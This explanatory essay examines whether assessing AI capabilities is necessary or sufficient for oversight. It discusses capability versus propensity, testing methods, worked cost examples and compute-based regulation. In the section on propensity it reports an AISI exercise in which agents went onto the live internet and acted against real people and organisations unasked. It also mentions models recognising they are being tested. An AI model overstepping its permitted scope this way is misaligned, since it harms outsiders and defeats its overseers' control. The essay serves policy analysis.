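# Is assessing AI capabilities necessary for oversight, and is it enough?

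## What do "capability assessment" and "oversight" mean?

Capability assessment is any organised attempt to find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, through tests, expert probing or trials with human users. Oversight is the power of people other than a system's builders to learn about it, judge it against a standard, and have it changed or stopped. AI policy has linked the two for several years. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the technical side of AI regulation, cites two examples. Testing played a key part in the voluntary commitments that AI companies and the British government agreed at the 2023 Bletchley summit, and Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them.

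Such rules rest on the idea that overseeing a system requires knowing what it can do. This may be false, or true only of some systems. Even if it is true, a regulator who knows exactly what a system can do may still be unable to do anything about it.

Most of the systems discussed here are models, which are programs, such as the ones behind chatbots, that a developer trains on very large amounts of data. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and works through many steps without a person directing each one.

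### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability is something an AI system can do when someone makes a serious effort to get it to. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is unusually good at computer security. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that it could identify and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser "when directed by a user to do so". (To exploit a flaw is to write code that uses it to crash or break into a system.) An earlier Anthropic model, Opus 4.6, had turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

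That finding does not show whether the model would attack anything unasked. That is a question of propensity, which is what an AI system tends to do when left to act, as distinct from what it can do. Some evidence about propensity came in July 2026 from AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, which ran seven models through 122 attempts at a hacking exercise on simulated networks. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that in ten of those runs, an agent went onto the live internet and acted against real people and organisations without being told to. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for most of the ten and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest.

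Safeguards are measures a developer adds to keep a capability from causing harm. One common safeguard is a classifier, a separate program that screens requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. The programmer Simon Willison found the result "entirely unsurprising" because AISI switches classifiers off for its tests and had deliberately given the agents internet access. The ten runs therefore show that the tendency exists in models without classifiers, but not how often the product that customers use would do the same.

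A person who wants to know how dangerous a flaw-finding model is needs to ask three things: whether it can find flaws, whether it does so unasked, and what stops a user from asking it to. The answers can vary independently. A skilled model with no inclination to attack is still a hazard if anyone can order it to, while a model that is inclined to attack but lacks the skill is mostly a nuisance. The skill is not bad in itself. Anthropic stresses that it helps owners repair their software as well as helping attackers break in.

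Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference between capability and propensity into mathematical form. They start from item response theory, a branch of the statistics of testing, which gives the chance that a test-taker succeeds at a task as

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance of success changes around b, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The chance of success is one half when ability equals difficulty, and more ability never lowers it.

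Propensities don't work like that. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the best expected value ($15, against $10 and $5), so a model that is too cautious gets it wrong and so does a reckless one. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

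Now θ stands for the propensity, and success is likely only while θ lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. As u goes to infinity, the right-hand factor becomes 1 and the formula reduces to the one for capability. Capability is therefore the special case in which having more never lowers the chance of success.

The team then used prompts to push six families of language models towards either extreme of four traits, including risk aversion, and estimated from their answers how far each had moved. Capabilities and propensities together predicted the models' performance better than either did alone, but the gain was uneven. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026) extend the method to 28 traits in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*. They trace the gain to the habit of answering without the necessary information, and to benchmarks where half the questions had no answer in the text provided.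 Neither paper measures a tendency to break into computers, but their results are good evidence that propensity is distinct from capability.

Developers already report capability and propensity separately. OpenAI describes its GPT-6 Astra model as better than its predecessor at "staying within its authorized scope", which is a claim about propensity. It lists evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, as one limit of that finding. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, developers also respond to the two differently: one that finds a dangerous skill may train the model to decline certain requests, while one that finds bad behaviour may disclose it or postpone the release.

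European policy makes much the same distinctions. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the AI Act, lists capabilities (such as offensive hacking and evading human oversight) separately from propensities (such as "lawlessness", a tendency to use capabilities harmfully). CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, interprets the chapter as requiring developers to look beyond capabilities for sources of risk. The distinction between propensities and safeguards is less clear, because the chapter counts training a model to refuse certain requests as a safeguard, and such training works by changing the model's propensities. Unlike a filter, which can be removed without changing the model, a trained refusal is part of the model.

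### How assessors measure capability

Assessors cannot observe a capability directly. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is displaying it successfully. Assessors infer competence from performance, so they put effort into elicitation, which means drawing out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Assessors use four main methods.

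The easiest assessment to run is a set of questions with known answers, called a benchmark. Anyone can rerun it, and the scores of different models are easy to compare. But the answers may have been in the model's training data, and Reuel and colleagues note that it is unclear how far correct answers on MMLU, a well-known benchmark of general knowledge, indicate understanding. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview scored so high on their existing security benchmarks that most of them could no longer measure improvement. When the model was tested on publicly known flaws, nobody could tell whether it had discovered them or remembered them, so the researchers turned to flaws that no one had found before.

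The tests were long tasks done with tools. In each run, the team put a program and its source code in a sealed environment without internet access and gave the model an instruction that amounted to "Please find a security vulnerability in this program." The model read the code, formed a guess, ran the program to check it, and wrote a report with a working demonstration if it found something. Another copy of the model then judged whether the report was worth pursuing. The team also graded results across roughly 7,000 starting points in open-source software, on a five-level scale from a simple crash to complete control of the program. Two earlier models had each reached the third level once, while Mythos Preview reached the fifth on ten separate targets. Tests like this are much closer to real use than a quiz is, but they cost more. A thousand runs on the OpenBSD operating system cost just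 under $20,000.

In expert probing, or red-teaming, specialists try to make a system behave badly or help with something harmful. They work without a fixed task list and follow up whatever looks promising. This can turn up abilities that no one thought to test for, but it depends heavily on who does the probing and takes a lot of labour. Experts also have to check a model's reported findings. Anthropic's outside contractors reviewed 198 of Mythos Preview's reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them.

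The last kind, called human uplift studies, compares people who have the model with people who don't. These studies address what policymakers often most want to know, which is how much more harm an ordinary person could do with the system's help. In an anecdote from Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for a way to take over a remote machine before going to bed, and woke up to a complete, working exploit. This suggests uplift, but an uplift study would add a matched group of engineers working without the model. Such studies are scarcer than the other kinds because recruiting and supervising people is expensive.

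### The steps of oversight

Suppose now that an overseer faces a flaw-finding model. The work falls into five steps:

1. Learn about the system: its capabilities and propensities, its safeguards, and who is going to use it.
2. Compare what it has learned with a standard, for instance a capability threshold (a stated level of ability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards or a halt).
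3. Decide whether the developer may go ahead, must change something, or must stop.
4. Enforce the decision, possibly against the developer's wishes.
5. Check that the change worked and that the system hasn't since become something else.

The European chapter asks developers to follow a similar cycle. They identify and analyse the risks, then judge whether those risks are acceptable. If not, they hold back, restrict or recall the model, add safeguards, and repeat the process. The developer does all of this itself and sends a report to the AI Office, the EU body responsible for such models. The process becomes oversight, in the sense used here, only where someone else can contest the developer's judgement.

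Capability assessment is used in the learning step and again in the final check. The comparison also depends on it, because the chapter requires developers to define their risk levels "in terms of model capabilities" and make them measurable, and nobody can apply such a standard without a measurement. Capability assessment does not help make the decision or enforce it.

A working system of oversight therefore seems to need four conditions: assessment, access (the assessors can examine the right version of the model and the right documents), incentives (both the testers and the developer have reason to want a true result), and authority (someone can act on the finding). Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic tested its own model, Mythos Preview, was concerned about what a general release might do, and limited the first users to selected companies and open-source developers. That may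 well have been the right decision, but it was Anthropic's to make, and a developer with different incentives could have released the model to everyone after seeing the same test results.

Of the three possible kinds of overseer, the closest to the developer is its own board. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which contains the European chapter, assigns a board committee to oversee risk management and bars the executive who monitors risk from also running research or product development. A board can stop a release on its own authority, but it is also responsible for the company's commercial success.

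Third-party assessors are organisations, other than the developer and the government, that test models or audit developers. To count as independent under the European code, they must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. NPR quotes an estimate that there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. Assessors can gather and compare information, but the developer normally decides how to act on it. Some now have employee-like access to a company's systems and staff, which is known as embedded assessment.

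Government bodies also differ in their technical staff and legal power. AISI has some of the strongest technical staff of any public body, but the experts who chaired the drafting of the European chapter say it has no regulation to enforce. The AI Office has a law to enforce, but the same experts urged the European Commission to hire many more specialists for it.

### Three claims about assessment

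People who call capability assessment the foundation of oversight may mean any of the following:

- Necessity: oversight is impossible without it.
- Usefulness: oversight is worse without it.
- Sufficiency: where there is good assessment, oversight will work.

The three claims need different evidence. One clear case of effective oversight that measured no capabilities would refute the necessity claim, at least for systems of that type, but not the usefulness claim. One case where assessors measured capabilities correctly and oversight still failed would refute the sufficiency claim but neither of the others. A person can therefore accept one claim and doubt another. Conrad Stosz of the research nonprofit Transluce told NPR that test results are among the industry's best evidence on safety, but that it is hard to say at any given point whether the tests are sufficient.

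Reuel and colleagues' survey of technical AI governance sorts the work by what it acts on (data, computing power, models, deployment) and by six "capacities". Assessment is the ability to evaluate systems, including their wider effects on society, so it is broader than measuring capabilities. Access is the ability to interact with a system and obtain information about it. Verification is the ability to check claims about a system, such as a developer's statement that it trained a model in a certain way. The other three are security against theft and tampering, operationalisation (turning legal or ethical goals into technical requirements), and monitoring of the AI industry as a whole. The list has no separate category for incentives or authority because the survey covers technical problems and these are mostly institutional, so we can't use the list to judge how much they matter.

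A talk by Bucknall, one of the survey's two lead researchers, gives a reason to take the separation seriously. In *An Overview of Technical AI Governance*, Bucknall (2025) argued that policymakers need to know what AI can and cannot do, and also how and where companies are developing it. He then showed developers' average scores on an index of what they disclose: 89% on capabilities, 47% on risks, 31% on safeguards and 15% on the effects of their systems in the world. A high score doesn't guarantee that the disclosures are accurate, and Bucknall allowed that the 15% might partly reflect a lack of good methods, since developers can't report effects that they don't know how to measure.

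## Why might oversight be impossible without capability assessment?

The claim that oversight depends on capability assessment often takes the form of a slogan. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, put it this way: "We cannot govern what we cannot measure." Written out in steps, the argument behind the slogan is roughly this:

1. To limit the harm that AI systems do, an overseer must be able to tell dangerous systems from harmless ones.
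2. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do.
3. The only way to find out what a system can do is to assess its capabilities.
4. So an overseer who does not assess capabilities cannot limit the harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises. Premises 2 and 3 are fairly strong, but premise 1 is much weaker because an overseer can restrict all systems without telling them apart.

### Who has made the argument

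In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build their own capacity to measure AI, which had already caught them off guard several times. For example, companies such as Clearview AI had spread facial recognition widely before governments could scrutinise it. Governments track inflation and road traffic, as they did COVID-19 cases during the pandemic, because they need the figures to make policy. For AI, they mostly convened experts when a problem came up, which Whittlestone and Clark thought was too slow.

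They predicted that, if nothing changed, companies would take advantage of the missing information to release harmful technology. They also expected the gap between what industry knew and what the state knew to widen until surprised policymakers passed hurried and badly informed laws. Finally, they predicted that industry would pay for measurement schemes that suited itself.

Whittlestone and Clark predicted bad oversight, not an absence of oversight. They wrote that better information would make the problems "more tractable", which is a claim that measurement is useful. Their predictions are also hard to check, because governments later adopted part of the proposal (Britain set up AISI in 2023). Much of what they wanted governments to measure, such as research papers, spending and computing power, isn't a capability.

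Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) made a narrower and stronger claim in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They wrote that developers and regulators who want to limit the risk of harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars "must be able to identify" the capabilities that create it. Test results would inform decisions about whether to train a model, whether and how to release it, what to tell outsiders, and how to secure it. The paper's 21 authors included Whittlestone and Clark, as well as staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

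Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused the model or it used them harmfully on its own. Because the rule assumes the worst about propensity, capability alone determines how cautious a developer has to be at the start. They concluded that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient, though by evaluation they meant tests of propensity as well as capability.

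Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, reached the same conclusion by considering the purpose of testing, which is to predict how a system will behave in use. For instance, a developer who trains a model to refuse dangerous requests has to evaluate the model to know whether the training worked. If Burden is right, every other safety measure depends on evaluation, because without it nobody knows which measures work.

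The slogan comes from a write-up of an October 2025 workshop on evaluating AI agents, attended by more than 40 experts. Tabassi and colleagues call better evaluation a "foundational prerequisite for credible governance". They also explain why current tests of agents are poor. For instance, an agent may behave differently each time it attempts the same task, and a single score on a fixed benchmark hides that variation. They compare the field to aviation in the Wright brothers' era, with impressive demonstrations under controlled conditions but little reliability outside them.

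Taken literally, the slogan would then mean that nobody can govern AI agents today. Tabassi and colleagues make the weaker claim that the gaps in measurement limit what policymakers can do. They also want to measure many things besides capabilities, including how an agent affects jobs and whether its users can keep control of it. The slogan could therefore be true of measurement in general but false of capability assessment.

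### Danger and capability

Premise 2, that danger depends on what a system can do, is nearly obvious for deliberate misuse. A model that cannot find software flaws is no use to someone trying to break into computer networks. Shevlane and colleagues add that even well-funded, determined terrorist groups often fail to cause large-scale harm, so a model would need considerable ability to help them succeed.

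Some systems do harm because they perform their task badly. One is COMPAS, which courts in several American states use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Researchers found that it predicted reoffending hardly better than untrained volunteers did, and journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly marked Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as others. A capability threshold would never catch this problem, but an ordinary accuracy test would. Assessment is therefore still useful here, but the assessor has to look for too little ability instead of too much.

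Shevlane and colleagues deliberately leave out such failures, along with what they call structural risks, which depend mainly on how AI interacts with society and the economy. They acknowledge that testing a model reveals less about structural risks. Premise 2 therefore describes the risks they had in mind well, but it doesn't cover all AI risks.

### Finding out what a model can do

Premise 3 is that only assessment reveals a system's capabilities. AI developers cannot calculate a model's abilities in advance the way engineers can calculate the load a bridge will bear. A model acquires its abilities during training, and often acquires some that its developer neither wanted nor expected.

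Even after training, a developer can have a model for a long time without knowing what it can do. OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in 2020. Many months later, researchers showed that, without any change to the model, it did much better on some problems if they prompted it to write out its reasoning step by step.

Forecasts are another source of information about capabilities, but they depend on assessment too. Researchers have to test a number of models to find scaling laws, which are regular relationships between the computing power that goes into a model and how well it performs. Whittlestone and Clark thought that governments could use scaling laws for early warning. Shevlane and colleagues recommended that developers test smaller models to forecast what a larger one will do, but warned that some abilities appear only at a larger scale and that performance on some tasks gets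 worse before it gets better.

So premise 3 is roughly right, but an assessment may not find everything. Burden uses mazes to explain one reason. Mazes vary in width, height, wall layout and other features, and the number of tests needed for a given level of coverage grows exponentially with the number of features. If a tester tries ten values of each feature, three features require a thousand tests and ten require ten billion. A general-purpose model can attempt tasks that vary in far more than ten ways.

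Testers therefore have to generalise from a small sample. Burden argues that they can only do this well if they know how difficult each task is. A score of 80% on a set of mazes is hard to interpret, because the mazes might all have been easy. Knowing the largest maze a system reliably solves is more informative, because testers can use it to predict how the system will do on mazes they haven't tried. Tests can miss a dangerous ability for many other reasons, some of them more serious.

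### Precedents from other industries

People who argue that oversight requires capability assessment often appeal to history. Shevlane and colleagues note that safety rules for food, drugs, airliners and cars all rely on tools for assessing the risks of new products. Fuel economy rules aren't safety rules, but they are a good case to examine because their history is long enough to show what measurement did and didn't achieve.

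In 1975 the US Congress created the Corporate Average Fuel Economy standards, largely in response to the 1973 oil embargo (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2006, *A Brief History of US Fuel Efficiency Standards*). The law called for passenger vehicles to double their efficiency to 27.5 miles per gallon within ten years. Such a target is useless unless everyone agrees on how to measure efficiency, since the same car uses very different amounts of fuel in a traffic jam and on an open road.

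A laboratory machine, the dynamometer, solved the problem. A technician places the car's drive wheels on its rollers and drives to a schedule that sets the speed for every second of the test. The technician can also adjust the rollers' resistance to account for the car's weight and for wind. According to a US government page, *How Vehicles Are Tested*, manufacturers test their own cars, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repeats about 10–15% of the tests. DieselNet's *USA*, a history of the rules, reports that the results combined two standard driving cycles, weighted 55% and 45%. The EPA calculated each manufacturer's average, and a different agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, set and enforced the standard.

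No agency could have enforced this rule's average of 27.5 miles per gallon without a repeatable way to measure fuel economy. But Congress had other ways to save fuel, such as raising the petrol tax, which can be collected without testing any car's fuel economy.

Measurement also did not keep the standards rising. Pew Charitable Trusts (2011), in *History of Fuel Economy*, summed up the record as "One Decade of Innovation, Two Decades of Inaction". The laboratories could measure fuel economy just as well during the two decades of inaction. Buyers had also moved towards light trucks, which burn more fuel and came under a separate standard. Light trucks made up a fifth of new vehicle sales when the law passed, and by 2002 they were outselling cars.

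Methane is a more recent example. Oil and gas sites leaked it for decades, and regulators could do little because they rarely knew where the leaks were. Satellites with infrared sensors can now trace a large leak to a particular site, so regulators know whom to order to fix it. The European Union has since added methane measurement to its rules for imported fossil fuels.

These cases are good evidence that measurement can make new kinds of regulation possible, but weaker evidence about capability assessment. A methane satellite detects harm as it happens, and a dynamometer measures in a laboratory what a car will do on the road, but a capability test shows what a model could do if somebody tried to make it. The closest AI equivalent of a methane satellite would be a system for detecting cyberattacks by AI agents, which is well worth having but measures incidents rather than capabilities.

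Milk regulation is a precedent for oversight without assessment. Raw milk sometimes carries dangerous bacteria. Many health authorities required dairies to pasteurise all milk instead of testing every batch and letting people drink the clean ones, and typhoid from milk became much rarer. The rule worked without anyone having to distinguish safe milk from unsafe milk, because pasteurisation is cheap and does little damage to milk that was already safe.

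### Overseers who cannot understand the system

A separate argument, made by Rost (2026) in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, starts from the overseer's abilities. Rost argues that theories of government assume that the people who hold power and the people who check them have roughly comparable minds. Central banks are one of Rost's examples. Most legislators are not experts in monetary policy, but with the help of staff economists they can see whether inflation is on target, question the bank's leaders, and replace them. These checks work separately, so a bank that explains itself badly still has to answer questions and can lose its leaders.

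Rost thinks the checks would fail together if the gap in ability became large enough. Legislators who could not judge the bank's performance themselves could not assess its explanations or its answers, and would not know when to replace anyone. If this is right, all the other checks depend on an overseer's ability to evaluate what it oversees.

The argument has two weaknesses as a defence of capability assessment. First, it mainly concerns a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) that holds authority over people. A regulator who inspects a company's product is in a much stronger position, because the product has no authority over the regulator. Second, the result may be circular. Rost takes standards from democratic theory, which requires that citizens be able to follow the reasons for a decision, and applies them to a being whose reasoning is by definition too advanced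 to follow. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. This shows that the standards are not impossible to meet, but a superintelligence would still fail some of them by definition.

In a companion paper, Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, applies the same standards to six arrangements that already exist. There are six standards, including accountability and corrigibility, which here means whether outsiders can correct or halt a system. Five of the arrangements form a scale, from those that oversee the simplest systems to those that oversee the most capable. Rost rated this many of the six standards as "strained" or "failing" for each:

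| Arrangement | Standards strained or failing |
|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | 3 |
| Medical devices under the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 1 |
| The EU's AI Act | 3 |
| AISI | 4 |
| AI companies' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The numbers seem to rise with the gap between system and overseer, but Rost admits that the sample cannot separate the effect of this gap from that of the quality of the institutions. Voluntary commitments cover the most capable systems but are also the weakest arrangement on the list, and they might fail just as badly if the systems were simple. Without voluntary commitments, the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which show little trend. Rost was also the only rater.

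The FDA has authorised more than 1,250 devices that use AI, and Rost rates its corrigibility as strong because the law lets it recall a device or withdraw permission to sell it. Rost rates AISI as "failing" on the same standard, despite its technical skill, because it cannot block a release or demand changes. Rost explains the difference by noting that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works inside. This counts against premise 1 of the necessity argument. The regulator would still need some reason to give the order, but that reason could be something other than a test result, such as the developer's refusal to answer questions.

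Rost also compares AI testing with the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors count centrifuges and measure traces of uranium. Those inspectors don't need to be able to build a bomb, but Rost thinks checking an AI system's capabilities requires an inspector as capable as the system.

This seems too strong. The untrained engineers who got an exploit from Mythos Preview could not have written it, but they could confirm that it worked by running it. People can often verify that an ability is present without having it themselves. Verifying that an ability is absent is much harder, because a model that fails a task might have succeeded with a more skilful tester. An overseer who wants to impose restrictions needs only evidence that an ability is present, while one who wants to lift them needs evidence that it is absent.

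### A worked example

A small calculation helps to separate what assessment adds from what an overseer can do without it. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that an overseer must decide which safeguards to require for a new model, and that:

- there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous;
- a dangerous model with ordinary safeguards does harm that costs 100;
- a harmless model with ordinary safeguards costs nothing;
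- strict safeguards cost 5 for either kind of model, and always prevent the harm.

An overseer with no capability test has to treat all models alike. Giving every model ordinary safeguards has an expected cost of 0.1 × 100 = 10 per model, while giving every model strict safeguards costs 5. The overseer should therefore require strict safeguards for every model, as health authorities did with milk. This halves the expected cost without any capability assessment.

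With a perfect test, the overseer could apply the strict safeguards only to the models that need them, and the expected cost would fall to 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that a test has a sensitivity of 80%, so that it catches 80% of dangerous models, and that it also raises a false alarm for 5% of harmless ones. If the overseer requires strict safeguards only for the models that the test flags, the expected cost has three parts:

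- dangerous models that the test catches: 0.1 × 0.8 × 5 = 0.4
- dangerous models that it misses: 0.1 × 0.2 × 100 = 2
- harmless models that it flags: 0.9 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.225

The total is 2.625, a little over half the cost of strict safeguards for every model. Only one model in eight now gets strict safeguards. However, 2% of all models are dangerous but don't get them, which could not happen when every model got them. The overseer has lowered the average cost by accepting a small chance of a very bad outcome.

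How good does the test have to be? If its sensitivity is s and false alarms stay at 5%, the expected cost is

0.1 × [5s + 100(1 − s)] + 0.225 = 10.225 − 9.5s

This equals 5 when s is 0.55. If the test catches fewer than 55% of dangerous models, the overseer should ignore it and require strict safeguards for every model, because strict safeguards are worth their cost of 5 whenever the chance of danger is above 5%. A model that passes a test that catches 80% of dangerous models has only a 2.3% chance of being dangerous, so it can go ahead with ordinary safeguards. If the test catches only 55%, a model that passes still has a 5% chance of being dangerous, so the pass gives the overseer too little reason to relax the safeguards.

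The result depends heavily on how bad the harm is. If the harm from a dangerous model is valued at 1,000 instead of 100, the test has to catch about 96% of dangerous models before it is worth using to relax safeguards. This is a problem for the necessity argument, which Shevlane and colleagues made specifically about extreme risks. The worse the possible harm, the stronger the case for restricting every model regardless of its test results, as long as the restrictions are effective and have few downsides.

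Strict safeguards are often costly. Suppose they cost 20 and the harm is again 100. Without a test, requiring them for every model costs 20, while ordinary safeguards leave an expected harm of 10, so the overseer does best to require nothing extra. With the 80% test, the expected cost falls to 4.5. This case most favours the claim that assessment is necessary, because an overseer who cannot tell the models apart has no good reason to act. It may also be the more realistic case. For example, Anthropic's limits on Mythos Preview left many software owners without a tool that could have helped them with repairs. Restricting every new model that way would sacrifice a great deal of benefit.

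The overseer's assumptions also depend on some assessment, because the overseer must have learned somehow that 10% of models are dangerous and that strict safeguards work. Burden's point about checking safety measures applies here. Similarly, scientists had to discover that milk carried bacteria and that heat killed them before anyone could sensibly require pasteurisation, although they did not have to repeat the discovery for each bottle. A defender of the necessity claim could therefore argue that somebody must assess some AI systems at some point, even if nobody assesses each one. That is much more plausible than the original claim. It would also require more assessment in AI than in dairy farming, because bacteria in milk stay much the same from year to year, whereas each new generation of models may have abilities that the last one lacked.

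Finally, suppose the overseer cannot impose safeguards and the developer will use ordinary ones regardless. The expected cost is then 10 whether there is no test, the 80% test or a perfect one. Better assessment makes no difference because nobody acts on the result. Whittlestone and Clark warned of a version of this danger in their own proposal, where a government might pay for a "measurement body" with no real connection to the people who make policy.

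A finding without legal force can still matter if it persuades the developer. In 2018 the Gender Shades research project tested commercial face-analysis systems and found that they worked less well for some people, depending on gender and skin type. The researchers had no power over the companies, but IBM responded by updating its system to reduce the bias.

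## Can AI be overseen without measuring its capabilities?

Several laws and proposals impose duties on AI developers whether or not anyone has tested their models. Some base these duties on the amount of computing used in training, some on the developer's spending, and some on harm that has already happened. Each is a possible counterexample to the claim that oversight requires assessing capabilities.

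To tell whether a rule depends on capability tests, we can ask what triggers it, what the overseer must know to apply it, and who sets and later changes its numbers. A rule can be triggered without such tests and still depend on them for everything that follows.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while a developer trains a model. More of it has usually meant a more able model, so legislators use it as a stand-in for ability. In the European Union the line is 10²⁵ operations, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood in July 2026. California's line, in a 2025 law called SB 53, is ten times higher, at 10²⁶. (The text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of an archive of AI legislation.)

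To apply such a rule, an overseer needs to know roughly how many chips ran, how fast, and for how long. The developer can estimate this before training begins, when there is no model to test. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, and it should favour definitions that developers can apply before training and that outsiders can verify.

In Europe, though, training compute above a threshold only creates a presumption that a model meets the legal test, which is whether it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations". A developer whose model is above the threshold can contest the presumption by showing from the model's capabilities that it poses no systemic risk, as Technology's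 Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. So regulators can begin with compute alone, but they need evidence about capabilities to decide the exceptions.

California classifies a general-purpose model as a "frontier model" if it was trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so classifying it requires no capability test. But large developers still need some way of testing capabilities. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Catastrophic means contributing to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

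Compute is also a worse stand-in for capability than it used to be. California's SB 1047, an earlier bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, also set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, OpenAI's next release after the veto was o1, a model that got better at mathematics and coding by working through a problem before answering, and that improved further with more computing for each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many leading models in those subjects and almost certainly fell below the threshold.

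Neither the European nor the Californian threshold counts the computing a model uses after release. Even for training, it isn't obvious what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask about training runs that fail and restart, models that keep learning in use, and synthetic data (training text written by another model). The European recital includes the computing that produced synthetic data. California's law mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which are forms of further training, but not synthetic data. The official amount of computing used to train the same model could therefore differ between the two.

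### How a compute threshold drifts

Even if everyone agreed on how to count, a fixed threshold would go out of date. Suppose that a model needs 10²⁶ operations today to reach some dangerous ability, and that better training methods cut the requirement to a third every year. After t years the requirement is

C(t) = 10²⁶ / 3ᵗ

That gives 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two, a ninth of the original. A developer could then build a model with the dangerous ability and stay far below California's threshold. The model would still be just above the European threshold, but about five weeks later the compute needed would fall below that too.

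The rate is uncertain, and it may differ between, say, hacking and biology. The drift is quick at any of these rates:

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time for the requirement to fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| twofold | a quarter | 3.3 years |
| threefold | a ninth | 2.1 years |
| fivefold | a twenty-fifth | 1.4 years |
| tenfold | a hundredth | 1 year |

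Progress can also come in jumps. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite a 2024 lecture in which Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, compared the technique behind o1 to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Taken at face value, that would equal more than ten years of efficiency tripling every year. But the figure is a claim from a talk, and part of the gain comes from using more computing on each answer.

As computing gets cheaper and the largest training runs get larger, a fixed compute threshold also covers many models that are no longer near the frontier. Which way a regulator should move the threshold depends on its purpose. If it is meant to pick out the most advanced models, the regulator can raise it as the largest runs grow, without anyone having to test models, as long as developers use similar methods. If it is meant to catch models that pose a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons,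 the regulator has to lower it and can learn how far only by testing smaller models.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) defends compute thresholds that trigger only light duties. If companies above the threshold only have to register their models with the government, the worst result of a badly placed threshold is some unnecessary paperwork. This is a good answer to the complaint that a threshold covers too many models, but it doesn't address the models that a threshold misses, a problem created by improving efficiency.

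### Rules for companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather regulate companies. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. It defines this research as work aimed at building models that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can. A regulator would need to know what the company was trying to build and how much it was spending, but not whether it had succeeded.

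They compare AI companies to banks. A drug takes years to develop and stays much the same once on the market, so American law regulates drugs one by one. Financial products change constantly, and a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product risky, so the law often regulates the bank itself. AI models change even faster than financial products, but the list of companies that can afford to build the best ones changes slowly.

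Some risks also don't come from any single model. A developer might let a foreign government steal a secret training method, or hire a saboteur. It might also have a skilled agent with no knowledge of biological weapons and a weaker model with a great deal, which might be dangerous only when used together. A capability test on either model alone would miss that danger.

The argument most relevant to capability assessment is about incentives. If finding dangerous capabilities brings a developer under regulation, the developer has a reason not to look for them. A rule triggered by spending removes that reason, because it covers the developer whatever its test results. If Ball and Ramakrishnan are right, regulators may get better assessments by not using them to decide which developers to regulate.

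One objection is that companies could split their spending among subsidiaries. Courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in other industries, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it would be especially obvious among the few companies at the frontier. California's law addresses it by counting the revenue of a developer and its affiliates together. The law's heaviest duties apply only to developers above the compute threshold whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million, so it already combines a model trigger with a company trigger. An earlier draft set the revenue threshold at $100 million, according to a California Assembly committee analysis.

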